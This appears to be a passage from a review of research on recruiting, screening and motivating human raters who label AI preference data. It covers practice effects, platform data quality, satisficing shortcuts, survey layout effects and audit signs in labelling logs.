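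A larger project then cast doubt on the original effect. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined results from 21 laboratories and 3,596 students. Among all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait. Among participants who obeyed the time limits, those under time pressure contributed 10.37 points more. But 65.9 per cent of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline, and excluding them leaves only the quick deciders in that group, who tend to be more generous anyway. This selection, rather than the deadline, could explain the difference.

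Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, later reported support for the original idea from tests designed to avoid such problems. But if hurrying people has little or no effect on cooperation in general, we can't attribute the lack of an effect among experienced participants to their experience. The evidence that people lose a cooperative intuition through repeated participation is too weak to extend to raters.

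There is also evidence that first reactions can change during repeated play. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* describes research in which players' first impulse became more selfish when most of the others were selfish, and more cooperative among cooperators. These players could learn from how the others behaved, but a rater who chooses between two answers usually gets no feedback on the choice unless a reviewer comments on it.

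### Which mechanisms could affect a rater

None of these experiments had people compare AI answers, so applying the results to raters is an inference. Robinson and colleagues list several ways repeated exposure might change responses, but add that few studies have shown such a change on Mechanical Turk. How plausible the inference is depends on the mechanism.

Memory of an earlier answer can have little direct effect, because exact repeats are rare. It matters more when a developer repeats a pair to check consistency, since a rater who remembers the first choice will look more consistent than one who judges afresh. The confusion that Woike found is a more likely problem. Suppose a rater has compared several hundred answers to health questions, and the answer with numbered steps was usually better. In the next pair, the numbered answer recommends a dangerous dose of a sleeping pill. A rater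 who recognises the type of comparison may choose that answer before reading the dose, much as some veterans answered 5 cents to an altered question that had a different answer. The risk is greatest when a new pair closely resembles the old ones but differs in an important detail.

Knowledge of the other condition probably matters much less when a rater compares two answers, because both are on the screen from the start. In Chandler and colleagues' experiment, the effect shrank most among people who had by then seen two versions of a task, which is a good reason not to assume that experience weakens raters' preferences by the same 25 per cent or so. Seeing other answers could still affect absolute scores. A rater who gives an answer 4 out of 5 on the first day may give a similar one 3 after seeing better ones. A test of two sets of instructions could also be spoiled if the same raters try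 both and keep applying the first set while using the second.

In paid rating, guessing the purpose can mean trying to work out which of the two answers came from the customer's newest model, as well as anticipating the reviewer. Someone who has read thousands of answers may recognise a model by its style and assume that the customer wants it to win. A one-time participant lacks the practice to recognise the model and has little reason to care which one it is.

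Survey researchers use the term "panel conditioning" for a related problem, in which earlier surveys change people's later answers. Questions about a topic can prompt people to form an opinion on it. People can also learn that a "yes" brings five follow-up questions and start answering "no". Rating forms can create the same incentive. If a form asks for a written explanation whenever a rater marks one answer as much better, "slightly better" is the quicker choice, and raters will discover this after a few tasks. Their recorded preferences would then become weaker even though their opinions had not changed.

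Practice effects are the most likely to carry over to preference rating, because the format stays exactly the same even when the content is new. Existing studies don't support a single prediction about how practice will change raters' answers. Zwaan and colleagues' participants became faster but still showed the effects being tested, so a rater who speeds up has not necessarily begun to judge differently. Most of Raoelison and De Neys's participants kept the method they started with, whether it was good or bad. Feedback may determine what raters learn from practice. Those who are told which factual errors they missed may get better at spotting them, while those told only that a reviewer disagreed may learn the reviewer's tastes. Without feedback, raters will most likely keep judging as they did in their first week, but faster.

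Raters who make thousands of similar comparisons may get bored, but experiments with a single repeat can't reveal much about this. Boredom could lead raters to put less effort into reading, as it may among people who take surveys for a living. It could also change what they like. A rater who has read the same cheerful opening line 3,000 times may start to prefer any answer without it, even when reading carefully, while a user who sees the line once a week may not mind it.

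## Choosing and screening raters

Whether a developer should recruit experienced raters depends on what the labels are for. Someone who has compared 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers may be bad at predicting what an occasional user likes but still be good at spotting mistakes. Many projects ask for both judgements in a single choice between A and B, which makes it hard to decide whom to recruit.

### What the rater is there to do

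Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that developers give to raters, often without saying which. In the extension role, raters judge cases that the developer's staff have no time for, as the staff would judge them, and the staff can overrule any label they disagree with. In the evidence role, raters tell the developer something it doesn't know, either about the facts or about what some community believes or prefers. In the authority role, a random or representative group of raters decides how the model should behave, and the developer has a reason to comply even when it thinks the group chose badly.

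Coyne gives examples of each. A company may reasonably decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, so raters who judge tone can extend the company's taste. Whether the chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine is a question of fact. Raters who judge whether it is offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs provide evidence about the community, because the answer depends on what people find offensive. Coyne would let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but someone still has to decide what the chatbot will discuss.

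Coyne's distinction helps to explain why people disagree about experience, although Coyne is not writing about that subject. For extension, weeks of practice and correction help because the rater learns what the staff want. The main risk is a habit picked up from a previous customer with different guidelines. For questions of fact, practice helps if it makes raters more accurate. Experience looks most harmful when the developer wants to know what ordinary users like, since a rater who has grown tired of bullet points no longer resembles those users. Even then, an experienced rater might be unusually good at predicting other people's tastes, and Coyne allows for such raters.

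Under the authority model, the objection to veterans applies even if they judge the same way as everyone else, because the group's claim to decide comes from random selection, and people who have stayed in a rating job for two years have largely selected themselves. Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives and juries. Courts choose new jurors for each trial, even though an experienced juror would presumably follow the evidence more easily.

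Problems arise when a project mixes the roles. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, which is extension, but part of their instructions told contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Coyne expects instructions like these to leave some raters guessing at company policy and others giving their own opinion. Experience could make this inconsistency worse, because veterans have had more practice guessing what a reviewer wants, while newcomers may just say what they think.

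Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements for separate qualities, with different raters and instructions for each. For the two answers about sleep, a developer could ask trained raters whether the advice on caffeine is right, and ask people who have never rated before which layout they prefer. This costs more, and the developer still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against layout when combining the results. If the developer trains on a single overall choice instead, each rater makes that decision privately.

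### Where experience helps

A developer might want raters who have experience with AI writing. Russell and colleagues (2025) found that people who often use chatbots are good at detecting AI-written text. A rater with this skill may notice stock phrases that a newcomer would mistake for careful writing. But the people in the study learned from using chatbots, not from filling in questionnaires. Detecting AI text is also a different task from choosing between two model-written answers.

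Some evidence links general practice at online tasks to better work, but it is inconsistent. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, recruited about 500 people from each of five sources. They scored each participant from 0 to 5, with one point for each of two attention checks passed, one for each of two sets of instructions summarised correctly, and one for not claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle. People who spent more hours a week on Mechanical Turk scored higher, while those who spent more hours on Prolific scored lower. In a second study six months later, hours made no difference on Prolific, and on Mechanical Turk more hours went with higher scores only among people whose main income came from the site.

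Prolific funded this research and its chief executive co-wrote the paper, but the lead author, who ran the studies, had no connection with the company. Peer and colleagues also point out that experienced workers may simply be better at recognising attention checks and tests of honesty. The lowest scores came from Mechanical Turk workers who called the site their main source of income but spent few hours on it. If that pattern holds for raters, developers should not treat everyone who rates for a living alike.

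Robinson and colleagues think experienced crowdworkers are also likely to tolerate complicated or tedious tasks better than newcomers and to drop out of long studies less often, though they say there is little research on this. For a six-week contract, this could matter as much as accuracy, because a developer has to find and brief a replacement for everyone who leaves.

### New and experienced workers compared

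Robinson and colleagues made the most direct comparison in two experiments on Mechanical Turk. They worked for TurkPrime, later renamed CloudResearch, so they had a commercial interest in showing that the platform still had plenty of good participants.

The first experiment used three postings of the same 15-minute survey, each paying $1 per worker. One posting had the usual filters, an approval rating of at least 95 per cent and more than 100 completed tasks (HITs). Another had no filters, and the third was open only to workers with fewer than 50 HITs. About 250 people completed each. The second experiment, nearly a year later, repeated the survey with about 150 people under the usual filters and 150 new workers, and raised the pay to $1.50.

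The survey had four attention checks and a personality questionnaire with ten pairs of opposite statements, such as "tends to be organized" and "tends to be disorganized". Answers to these pairs gave a consistency score, on which 100 is perfect and random answers average about 70. Participants also did the three puzzles of the Cognitive Reflection Test and a trolley dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Some were asked whether they would turn a runaway trolley onto another track, and others whether they would push a bystander into its path. Most people accept the first and reject the second, and the table gives the difference between the two acceptance rates in percentage points.

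| Measure | First experiment: usual filters | First: no filters | First: under 50 HITs | Second: usual filters | Second: under 50 HITs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all four attention checks | 81.2% | 78.8% | 78.6% | 90.7% | 78.8% |
| Average time, minutes | 12.7 | 12.8 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| Consistency score | 93.4 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| Trolley difference, points | 48.4 | 39.2 | 73.5 | 48.3 | 61.4 |
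| Puzzles solved, out of 3 | 2.01 | 1.74 | 1.28 | 2.03 | 0.83 |
| Had seen the puzzles before | 75.0% | 71.4% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 20.5% |

In the first experiment, new workers passed the attention checks about as often as the others, took longer and answered more consistently. Nearly 12 per cent of the workers who met the usual filters had consistency scores too low to distinguish from random answering, compared with 3.5 per cent of the new workers. In the second experiment, the new workers' pass rate was 12 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and their advantage in consistency was too small to rule out chance.

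The larger trolley effect among new workers fits the research on repeated participation. In the first experiment, 64 per cent of the workers recruited with the usual filters who read the version with the track said they had seen it before, compared with 14 per cent of the new workers. The difference in the trolley effect between the two groups was again too small to rule out chance in the second experiment, which was less than half the size of the first. Framing and anchoring effects were about the same for new and experienced workers in both experiments. Only the differences in speed and puzzle scores were clear both times. New workers took five or six minutes longer, which could mean that they read more carefully or that they were still getting used to the platform.

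The groups also differed in politics and religion. In the first experiment, 48 per cent of the workers selected with the usual filters were Democrats, compared with 31 per cent of the new workers, and 38 per cent were Christians, compared with 54 per cent. If political or religious views affect which chatbot answers people like, a filter on experience will change the preference data even if no worker has formed habits through practice.

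Removing the filters brought in almost no newcomers. Of the 250 or so workers in the unfiltered sample, only seven had completed fewer than 100 HITs, 85 per cent had completed more than 1,000, and 63 per cent had completed at least 5,000. Experienced workers were online more and took most of the places. A developer who wants newcomers therefore has to set a maximum number of HITs. Even with a maximum of 5,000, participants would tend to cluster just below it, so Robinson and colleagues recommend reserving some places for workers with fewer than 100 HITs.

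They also checked whether such people would take part. From a list of 17,198 workers who had done between 1 and 100 HITs in the previous month, they invited 100 at random, and 48 completed the study. That is encouraging for a short survey, but they had no data on whether new workers do well on tasks that last an hour or more. Preference contracts last for weeks, so a developer who wants fresh judgements throughout has to keep replacing raters.

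### Whom the usual screens select

An approval rating is the share of a person's submissions that customers accepted. It is less informative than it looks because nearly everyone's is high. In the unfiltered sample, Robinson and colleagues could confirm a rating of at least 95 per cent for all but four workers. Peer and colleagues found a median of 98 per cent on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific. One reason, according to *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, is that universities generally expect researchers to pay everyone who finishes a study, however poor the answers, so inattentive people and automated accounts are seldom rejected. Robinson's team still recommends requiring 95 per cent, because workers who know that a rejection will lose them future work have a reason to try.

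Requiring a minimum number of completed tasks selects directly for experience, but by 2024 it offered little protection against poor data on Mechanical Turk. In *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Careful participants who agree with one statement should usually disagree with the other, so responses to the two should be negatively correlated. Kay recruited 100 people from Prolific, 100 from CloudResearch's newer platform Connect, 400 from Mechanical Turk without filters, and 600 Mechanical Turk workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rating above 95 per cent.

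On Prolific, 85 per cent of the pairs had a clearly negative correlation, and on Connect 78 per cent did. In each Mechanical Turk sample, 26 of the 27 pairs had a positive correlation. For the two statements about talking, the correlation was −0.48 on Prolific, 0.46 among unfiltered Mechanical Turk workers and 0.27 among filtered ones. Kay then removed everyone who had answered too fast, given the same response to more than half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. This removed 47 per cent of the unfiltered workers and 61 per cent of the filtered ones. Evidently many workers with thousands of approvals between them had kept their good records while answering carelessly.

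These results look very different from those of Robinson's team, who had found both new and experienced workers reasonably attentive several years earlier. The platform had probably changed in the meantime, and the filter went from unnecessary to useless. A developer should therefore test a filter on its current raters instead of relying on an old recommendation.

"Master" status, which the Anthropic researchers required at first, was a stronger version of the same idea. Amazon, as quoted by Kay, described Masters as people who had shown "superior performance while completing thousands of tasks". The status ended with the marketplace, but a data company can produce the same result if it keeps a list of trusted raters who qualify by completing a lot of work that customers accept.

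Attention checks have a related weakness because experienced workers recognise them. Hauser and Schwarz (2016) found that Mechanical Turk workers passed online checks more often than students in a university pool, which Robinson and colleagues cite as evidence that workers learn from earlier studies. A high pass rate may therefore reflect familiarity with checks as much as careful reading of the rest of the task.

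*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared five sources of participants and found that workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific differed little on easy, familiar checks but clearly on tests of what they had taken in. On Mechanical Turk, 98 per cent could answer "what is 3 x 4?" and 94 per cent selected "strongly agree" when told to, close to the figures for Prolific. But only 52 per cent could say which of three short videos they had watched, compared with 83 per cent on Prolific. When the same question about green energy appeared twice in the survey, the correlation between the two answers was 0.54 on Mechanical Turk and 0.87 on Prolific.

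Checks can also fail honest people who are paying attention. Douglas and colleagues describe a participant who was shown the statement "All my friends are aliens" and reasoned that we would all be aliens if there were life elsewhere. For preference data, a better check would be an ordinary-looking pair of answers in which the longer, tidier one contains a serious mistake that anyone reading it would see. The right choice is known, and a rater can't find it by looking for the words "select strongly agree".

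Some developers instead compare a rater's labels with their own. Coyne recounts that the InstructGPT team treated 75 per cent agreement with the researchers as a soft minimum when choosing contractors. Such a test is more reliable when it includes more comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a candidate whose long-run agreement is 70 per cent has about a 42 per cent chance of reaching 75 per cent. With 100 comparisons, that chance falls to about 16 per cent, while a candidate whose long-run agreement is 80 per cent still passes about nine times in ten.

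The comparisons in the test determine what it measures. Suppose 60 of 100 test whether candidates spot factual errors and 40 test their preferences in style, and the researchers like short answers. A candidate who catches every error but prefers the longer answer in every style comparison scores 60 and doesn't get the job. That makes sense if raters are meant to extend the researchers' judgement, but if they are meant to represent users, the developer has excluded disagreement it was paying to learn about. Experienced raters may also do well on such a test because they have become good at working out what a customer wants.

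The Anthropic team used no such test, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. Coyne thinks this approach treated raters as evidence, but notes that the team also discussed hard cases with them in a shared channel. Those conversations may have been necessary for the work, but they also gave the regular raters a chance to learn the researchers' opinions.

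### Comparisons between platforms

Prolific and CloudResearch have each published results that favour their own platform. In the first study by Peer and colleagues, 69 per cent of Prolific participants passed both attention checks, compared with about 46 per cent of workers recruited from Mechanical Turk, whether directly or through CloudResearch. The researchers used no quality filters on any platform. Litman, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?*, objected that this meant switching off filters that CloudResearch recommends and in some cases applies by default. All four authors worked for CloudResearch, and when they repeated the study with the filters on, their company's data was better than Prolific's.

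Peer's team ran their second study with filters on every platform. On a scale from 0 to 7, Prolific averaged 5.87, CloudResearch 5.78 and Mechanical Turk 4.55. The difference between Prolific and CloudResearch could easily have been due to chance. CloudResearch participants passed more attention checks, while Prolific participants were somewhat less likely to claim to have solved impossible puzzles.

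Douglas and colleagues, who took no money from any platform, reached a similar ranking. They counted participants as high quality only if they failed at most one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, gave no nonsensical comments, said their own data were good, and did not appear to share an account or location with anyone else. By this standard, 68 per cent of participants were high quality on Prolific, 62 per cent on CloudResearch, 53 per cent on the survey company Qualtrics's panels and 26 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Each high-quality participant cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $8.17 on Qualtrics and $4.36 on Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk was the cheapest platform per participant, but more than twice as expensive as Prolific per high-quality participant.

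Experience does not explain this order. The median CloudResearch participant reported taking 800 surveys in the past year, compared with 170 on Prolific, 130 on Mechanical Turk and 50 on Qualtrics. CloudResearch came close to the top, but Mechanical Turk came last even though its participants were about as experienced as Prolific's. How a platform checks its members probably matters more than how many surveys they have taken.

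Commercial survey panels are one place to look for less practised people. *Online panels in social science research*, by Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), suggests that panel members are more diverse than Mechanical Turk workers and probably less familiar with behavioural studies. But only about 22 per cent of the Qualtrics and Dynata panel members in Peer's first study passed both attention checks, and recruiting them took several times as long.

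All of these comparisons concern surveys. A rater could pass every attention check, report their age truthfully and give the same opinion twice, and still choose the longer chatbot answer out of habit. The results can help a developer avoid careless raters, but they don't show which platform's raters have preferences closest to those of users.

### False claims made to qualify

Screening questions give people a reason to lie, because the right answer brings paid work. Peer and colleagues tested this by telling participants about a better-paid future study and asking whether they qualified. The study was for people several years older than the participants had said they were. According to *Erratum to Peer et al. (2021) Data quality of platforms and panels* (2022), a technical error affected this test. A reanalysis still found more false claims on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific or CloudResearch,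 but the finding may apply only to men.

A specialist project can end up with mostly unqualified raters even if few people lie about their qualifications. Suppose 1,000 raters see an advertisement for nurses. Twenty are nurses and say so, and 5 per cent of the other 980 falsely claim to be nurses. The project then has 20 nurses and 49 impostors, so 71 per cent of its raters are unqualified, although more than 95 per cent of the people who answered told the truth. At the same rate of lying, rarer qualifications lead to a higher proportion of impostors.

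In *On Recruiting Experienced GitHub Contributors for Interviews and Surveys on Prolific*, Ebert, Serebrenik and colleagues (2022) looked for software developers using Prolific's filter for people with programming knowledge. Their own screening study showed that most of the people who passed the filter had none, and they gave up on the platform for that project. Prolific tells its customers that participants supply most of the filter answers themselves.

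One of Kay's results suggests that the prospect of work can also make people pay attention. On Mechanical Turk, the only pair of statements without a clearly positive correlation was "I consider myself a Democrat" and "I consider myself a Republican". Kay suspects that participants took more care with these because they thought the answers might qualify them for later studies, though the capital letters may also have drawn their attention.

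Testing a skill is safer than asking about it. A developer can ask candidates who say they can program to find the bug in ten lines of code. Previous rating experience is harder to test, so the developer should ask about it before describing the job, and mix the question in with others, so that candidates can't tell whether the project wants experienced raters or beginners.

### Choosing a recruitment method

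A developer who recruits on Prolific can filter participants by their number of previous submissions, as Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study?* recommends for researchers who want more or less experienced participants. For recruiting newcomers, Damer gave the example of a limit of fewer than ten studies. A developer can also deliberately mix experienced and inexperienced workers. Robinson and colleagues suggested giving 30 per cent of places to workers with more than 1,000 HITs and 70 per cent to those with fewer, roughly their shares of the workforce. For preference data, a mixture also lets the developer compare the two groups' choices on the same pairs.

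| Recruitment choice | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| High approval rating and a minimum number of tasks | Fast recruitment; a reason for workers to protect their record | Mostly veterans, and little protection where customers seldom reject bad work |
| Prolific's submissions filter with a low maximum | People new to studies on Prolific | Possible experience elsewhere; constant replacement on long projects |
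| Prolific's submissions filter with a high minimum | People used to online tasks, who may be likelier to stay | Raters less like ordinary users |
| Fixed shares of new and experienced raters | A direct comparison of their choices | More administration, and fewer labels from each group |
| Commercial survey panel | More varied and probably less practised people | Slower and dearer recruitment; more failed attention checks |
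| Test of agreement with the developer's labels | Raters who apply the guidelines as the developer would | Loss of people whose tastes differ from the developer's |
| Test of subject knowledge | Better judgement of facts; fewer impostors | Time to write and renew the questions; a narrower pool |

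## Shortcuts that avoid reading the answers

Raters who are paid per comparison can earn more by skipping the reading, even after they have passed a developer's tests. Suppose each answer in a pair is 600 words long and a rater reads 240 words a minute, so reading both takes five minutes. At $1 a comparison, a rater who reads everything earns $12 an hour, while one who glances at the opening lines and decides after a minute earns $60. Hourly pay removes this incentive, unless the employer also sets a quota of comparisons.

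### Satisficing in a rating task

In 1991 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick set out a theory of this kind of behaviour, which he called satisficing. He argued that it becomes more likely as a question gets harder, and less likely as a person's ability and motivation rise. In the weak form, people think about the question but search their memory less thoroughly than they could, or weigh what they find carelessly. In the strong form, they skip the thinking and give a response that looks reasonable.

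Most shortcuts known from surveys have a plausible equivalent in comparing AI answers. The equivalents in the table and the traces each would leave in the data are inferences.

| Form | Shortcut in a survey | Equivalent for a rater | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Taking the first acceptable option | Reading the left answer, finding it fine and skimming the right one | More choices of the left side |
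| Weak | Agreeing with whatever the question asserts | Confirming a label that software has filled in | Uncorrected wrong suggestions |
| Strong | Giving every item in a block the same score | Marking every preference "slightly better" | Almost no variation in strength |
| Strong | Saying "don't know" | Marking every pair as a tie | Ties where one answer has an obvious error |
| Strong | Answering at random, or always in the same position | Clicking either side, or always the left | Different choices when a pair returns with its sides swapped |

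Under the theory, practice should reduce satisficing by making the task easier and raising a rater's ability, but judging 3,000 similar comparisons may increase it by wearing down the rater's motivation.

Some choices carry no information even when the rater has tried. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that a routine greeting gives people little to have a preference about, but they still have to give a rating. A developer who penalises ties on such pairs will get arbitrary choices instead.

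Pay can also directly reward reading the answers. A developer can offer annotators (people who label data) a bonus for correctly answering golden questions, which have known answers, like attention checks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) favours motivating annotators in advance over cleaning up their labels afterwards. It says noise in preference labels often exceeds 20 per cent, though what looks like noise can include honest disagreement as well as carelessness.

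The bonus may have to be large. In the example above, skimming saves four minutes, worth 80 cents at $12 an hour. If one comparison in 20 is a golden question and a skimmer gets half of them wrong, skimming causes one failure in every 40 comparisons. Each failure would have to cost the rater $32 to cancel the gain. Few projects would fine anyone that much for a $1 task, so deterrence probably has to come mainly from the prospect of losing future work. Shorter answers also help, because skimming them saves less time.

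### Effort among people who take many surveys

Survey companies have long worried that professional participants rush through questionnaires for the money. *Professional respondents in non-probability online panels* (Hillygus, Jackson and Young, 2014) tested this on 1,000 American adults whom the polling company YouGov interviewed before and after the 2010 congressional elections. Participants had taken an average of 4.5 surveys in the previous four weeks, and more than half belonged to several panels.

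The busiest participants did not rush, taking 44 minutes on average compared with 39 for the others, though this difference could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for age, education and similar characteristics. They also reported making more effort, were no more likely to give the same response to a whole block of questions, and were more likely to return for the second interview. The statistical model predicted that 15 per cent of people who had taken one survey in the past month would drop out, compared with less than 1 per cent of those who had taken 30.

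On other measures, people in more panels did worse. Their rate of "don't know" responses was 0.57 percentage points higher for each additional panel, so the rate for someone in ten panels would be about five points higher than for someone in one. They also skipped more questions and more often typed junk into the text boxes. Hillygus and colleagues suspected that many of these people simply knew little about politics. When the researchers controlled for political knowledge, five of the six relationships between survey-taking and these behaviours were no longer statistically significant.

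That result is reassuring but not conclusive. The knowledge score came from the same survey, so people who were not trying would have scored badly on it too. Controlling for the score may therefore have hidden some real satisficing.

Removing the professionals would have made the sample less like the public. Among people in a single panel, 91 per cent knew which party controlled the House of Representatives, compared with 74 per cent of those in three or more. In a telephone survey of a random sample a few months later, 38 per cent knew. The professionals had joined for the money, and the others probably because they liked politics. A developer who recruits only people keen on chatbots could likewise get a group unlike the public.

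Other studies of survey panels also find little harm. Matthijsse, De Leeuw and Hox (2015), in *Internet panels, professional respondents, and data quality*, analysed 19 panels that together covered 90 per cent of the people in Dutch online market research. They distinguished four types of participant, from professionals to altruists, and concluded that the professionals were no great threat to data quality. An earlier analysis of the same project, which Hillygus and colleagues describe, classed 17 per cent of participants as professionals. The professionals' answers no longer differed from other participants' once the analysts allowed for gender, income and how urban their area was.

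*Professional Respondents in Opt-in Online Panels* reports on four surveys of about 2,400 people each. Professionals were the most likely to say they had joined for the money, but novices were the most likely to give low-quality answers. This may be partly because careless people drop out before they count as professionals.

Some research supports the suspicion that experienced participants take shortcuts. Hillygus and colleagues cite several studies in which experienced participants finished faster, and one in which they chose the first option more often and gave more similar answers to questions on the same screen. Findings differ partly because researchers define excessive participation differently. Some call four surveys a month excessive, while others set the limit at 30.

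Whether people take shortcuts may depend more on the questionnaire than on the type of person answering it. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* followed the same panel members through several surveys and found no age or education group that took shortcuts consistently. This is a reason for developers to improve the task before excluding people who rate for a living. One simple improvement is an "I can't judge this" button, so that a rater who knows nothing about tax law doesn't have to choose between two answers about it. However, panel members meet new topics in every survey, and nobody has shown that they would stay as careful through six weeks of comparing chatbot answers.

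### Learning to avoid follow-up questions

The clearest example of a learned shortcut is answering "no" to avoid the follow-up questions that a "yes" brings. In a survey about household purchases, questions about the price, the tax and the shop can come straight after each "yes". In the grouped format, they come after the questions about all the purchases, so participants learn about the follow-up questions too late to avoid them.

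Earlier studies had found more "yes" answers in the grouped format, but some people say "yes" to almost anything, so the extra "yes" answers might have been false. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, checked this by linking answers from a telephone survey to administrative records. The grouped format was more accurate. When each "yes" led straight to more questions, participants learned the pattern and began to answer "no". The researchers add that this does not always happen.

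People seem to learn the shortcut during a single interview, and further experience does not make the problem worse. Bach and Eckman (2018), in *Motivated misreporting in web panels*, found the same difference between formats in two consecutive months of an online panel, but the answers did not get worse from one month to the next. *Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman's overview of her research, describes an analysis of more than 10,000 people who completed four waves of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which the quality of their answers tended to improve. In a separate analysis, she estimated that respondents already underreported purchases by about five percentage points in the survey's first wave.

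Two early reports from a project on paid online work had mixed results. *Data Quality Concerns in Scientific Tasks*, by Hsieh, Eckman and colleagues, compared workers on Mechanical Turk with members of an online survey panel. In a half-hour survey, the expected difference between formats appeared only among the Mechanical Turk workers. In *Motivated misreporting in crowdsourcing*, Hsieh, Sanders and colleagues report no significant difference in the survey overall, and think the crowdworkers were less likely to cut corners than the panel members.

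The project also had people code 40 photographs of buildings after the Haiti earthquake, a task closer to a rater's work. They marked whether they could see a beam, column, slab or wall and, if so, whether it was damaged. This time people said "yes" to the visibility questions more often when the follow-up came immediately, an average of 87 times compared with 69 in the grouped format. Mechanical Turk workers said "yes" 89 times on average, compared with 65 for the panel members, and spent longer on the training materials. More "yes" answers are not necessarily more accurate, but these workers were evidently not avoiding extra questions.

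There is therefore good evidence that survey respondents learn to avoid answers that lead to extra work, but it is only plausible that raters do the same. Preventing it costs little. If a form asks for a written reason only after "much better", the developer can instead ask for one after every choice, or after a random tenth of them. Raters should find out whether they have to write a reason only after they choose, and their pay should cover the writing.

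### What layout and order do to labels

The layout of a labelling task can change its results even without follow-up questions. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 annotators on Prolific to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and up to 50 tweets. Every layout covered the same tweets and used the same definitions.

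| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet; tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

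The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Satisficing would explain the result, since an annotator can tick one box and move on without considering the other. But the tweets had no agreed correct labels, so the single screen could also have prevented over-labelling.

Annotators went through their tweets twice, once to look for hate speech and once for offensive language. The share of tweets they labeled offensive was 4.6 percentage points lower when they looked for offensive language second, after judging at most 50 tweets for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators may have been tired by the second pass. Another possibility is that judging hate speech first made ordinary insults seem mild. A developer can test the first explanation by shortening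 the session or adding a break, which should shrink the difference if tiredness caused it.

The layouts also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout and compared their predictions for tweets outside the training set. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the model from the single-screen layout agreed with the other four at only 0.68 to 0.75 for offensive language, while those four agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. Its accuracy on a test set that mixed all five layouts was 77 per cent, while the others reached 79 or 80.

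Rating forms often list possible faults beneath each answer for raters to tick if they apply. If the single-screen result carries over, raters will report fewer faults with such a list than with separate yes/no questions. A developer could use separate questions for serious faults, such as dangerous advice, and the list for the rest. If the developer changes the layout halfway through a contract, the effect on the ratings could be mistaken for a change in the raters.

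An annotator's label can also depend on the item that came just before. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined three crowdsourced datasets and found clear evidence of this. After giving one label, a person may be more or less likely to give it again, and a poor item can raise or lower the score of the next one. For example, a mediocre answer might get 4 out of 5 because it followed a terrible one. Showing each rater the comparisons in a different random order does not stop this, but it prevents the same pair from always benefiting.

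### Signs in the labelling logs

Many labelling tools record which label each person chose and when, so an auditor can look for shortcuts without asking the annotators. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, did this for 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Three students, all native speakers, labelled the tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500.

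Agreement among the students fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Runs of the same label also got longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on "autopilot".

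Run lengths need a baseline, because labels in random order also form runs. The average length of those runs is 1 divided by 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the labels. In the finished dataset, 15 per cent of the tweets were positive, 42 per cent negative and 43 per cent neutral, which gives an average of about 1.6. A student who marked 60 per cent of a batch neutral, 30 per cent negative and 10 per cent positive would average 1.85 even if they considered every label carefully. An auditor should therefore shuffle each person's labels within a batch many times and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

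Speed was a poor warning sign. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but most of the speedup came early, while agreement was still high. The steepest fall in agreement, from 82 to 64, came after the students had stopped getting faster. Tweets that all three agreed on took about as long to label as tweets they disagreed on. A developer who removes the fastest raters could lose people who have merely become efficient.

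Agreement was most closely related to how close together in time the students worked. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute, agreement was 98, compared with 65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this to a shared working context, and note that the later batches clashed with tests and end-of-term deadlines. The tool hid the students' labels from one another, but students who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other may have been sitting together and talking. The recommendation to have everyone finish a batch within a short period could therefore raise agreement without improving the judgements.

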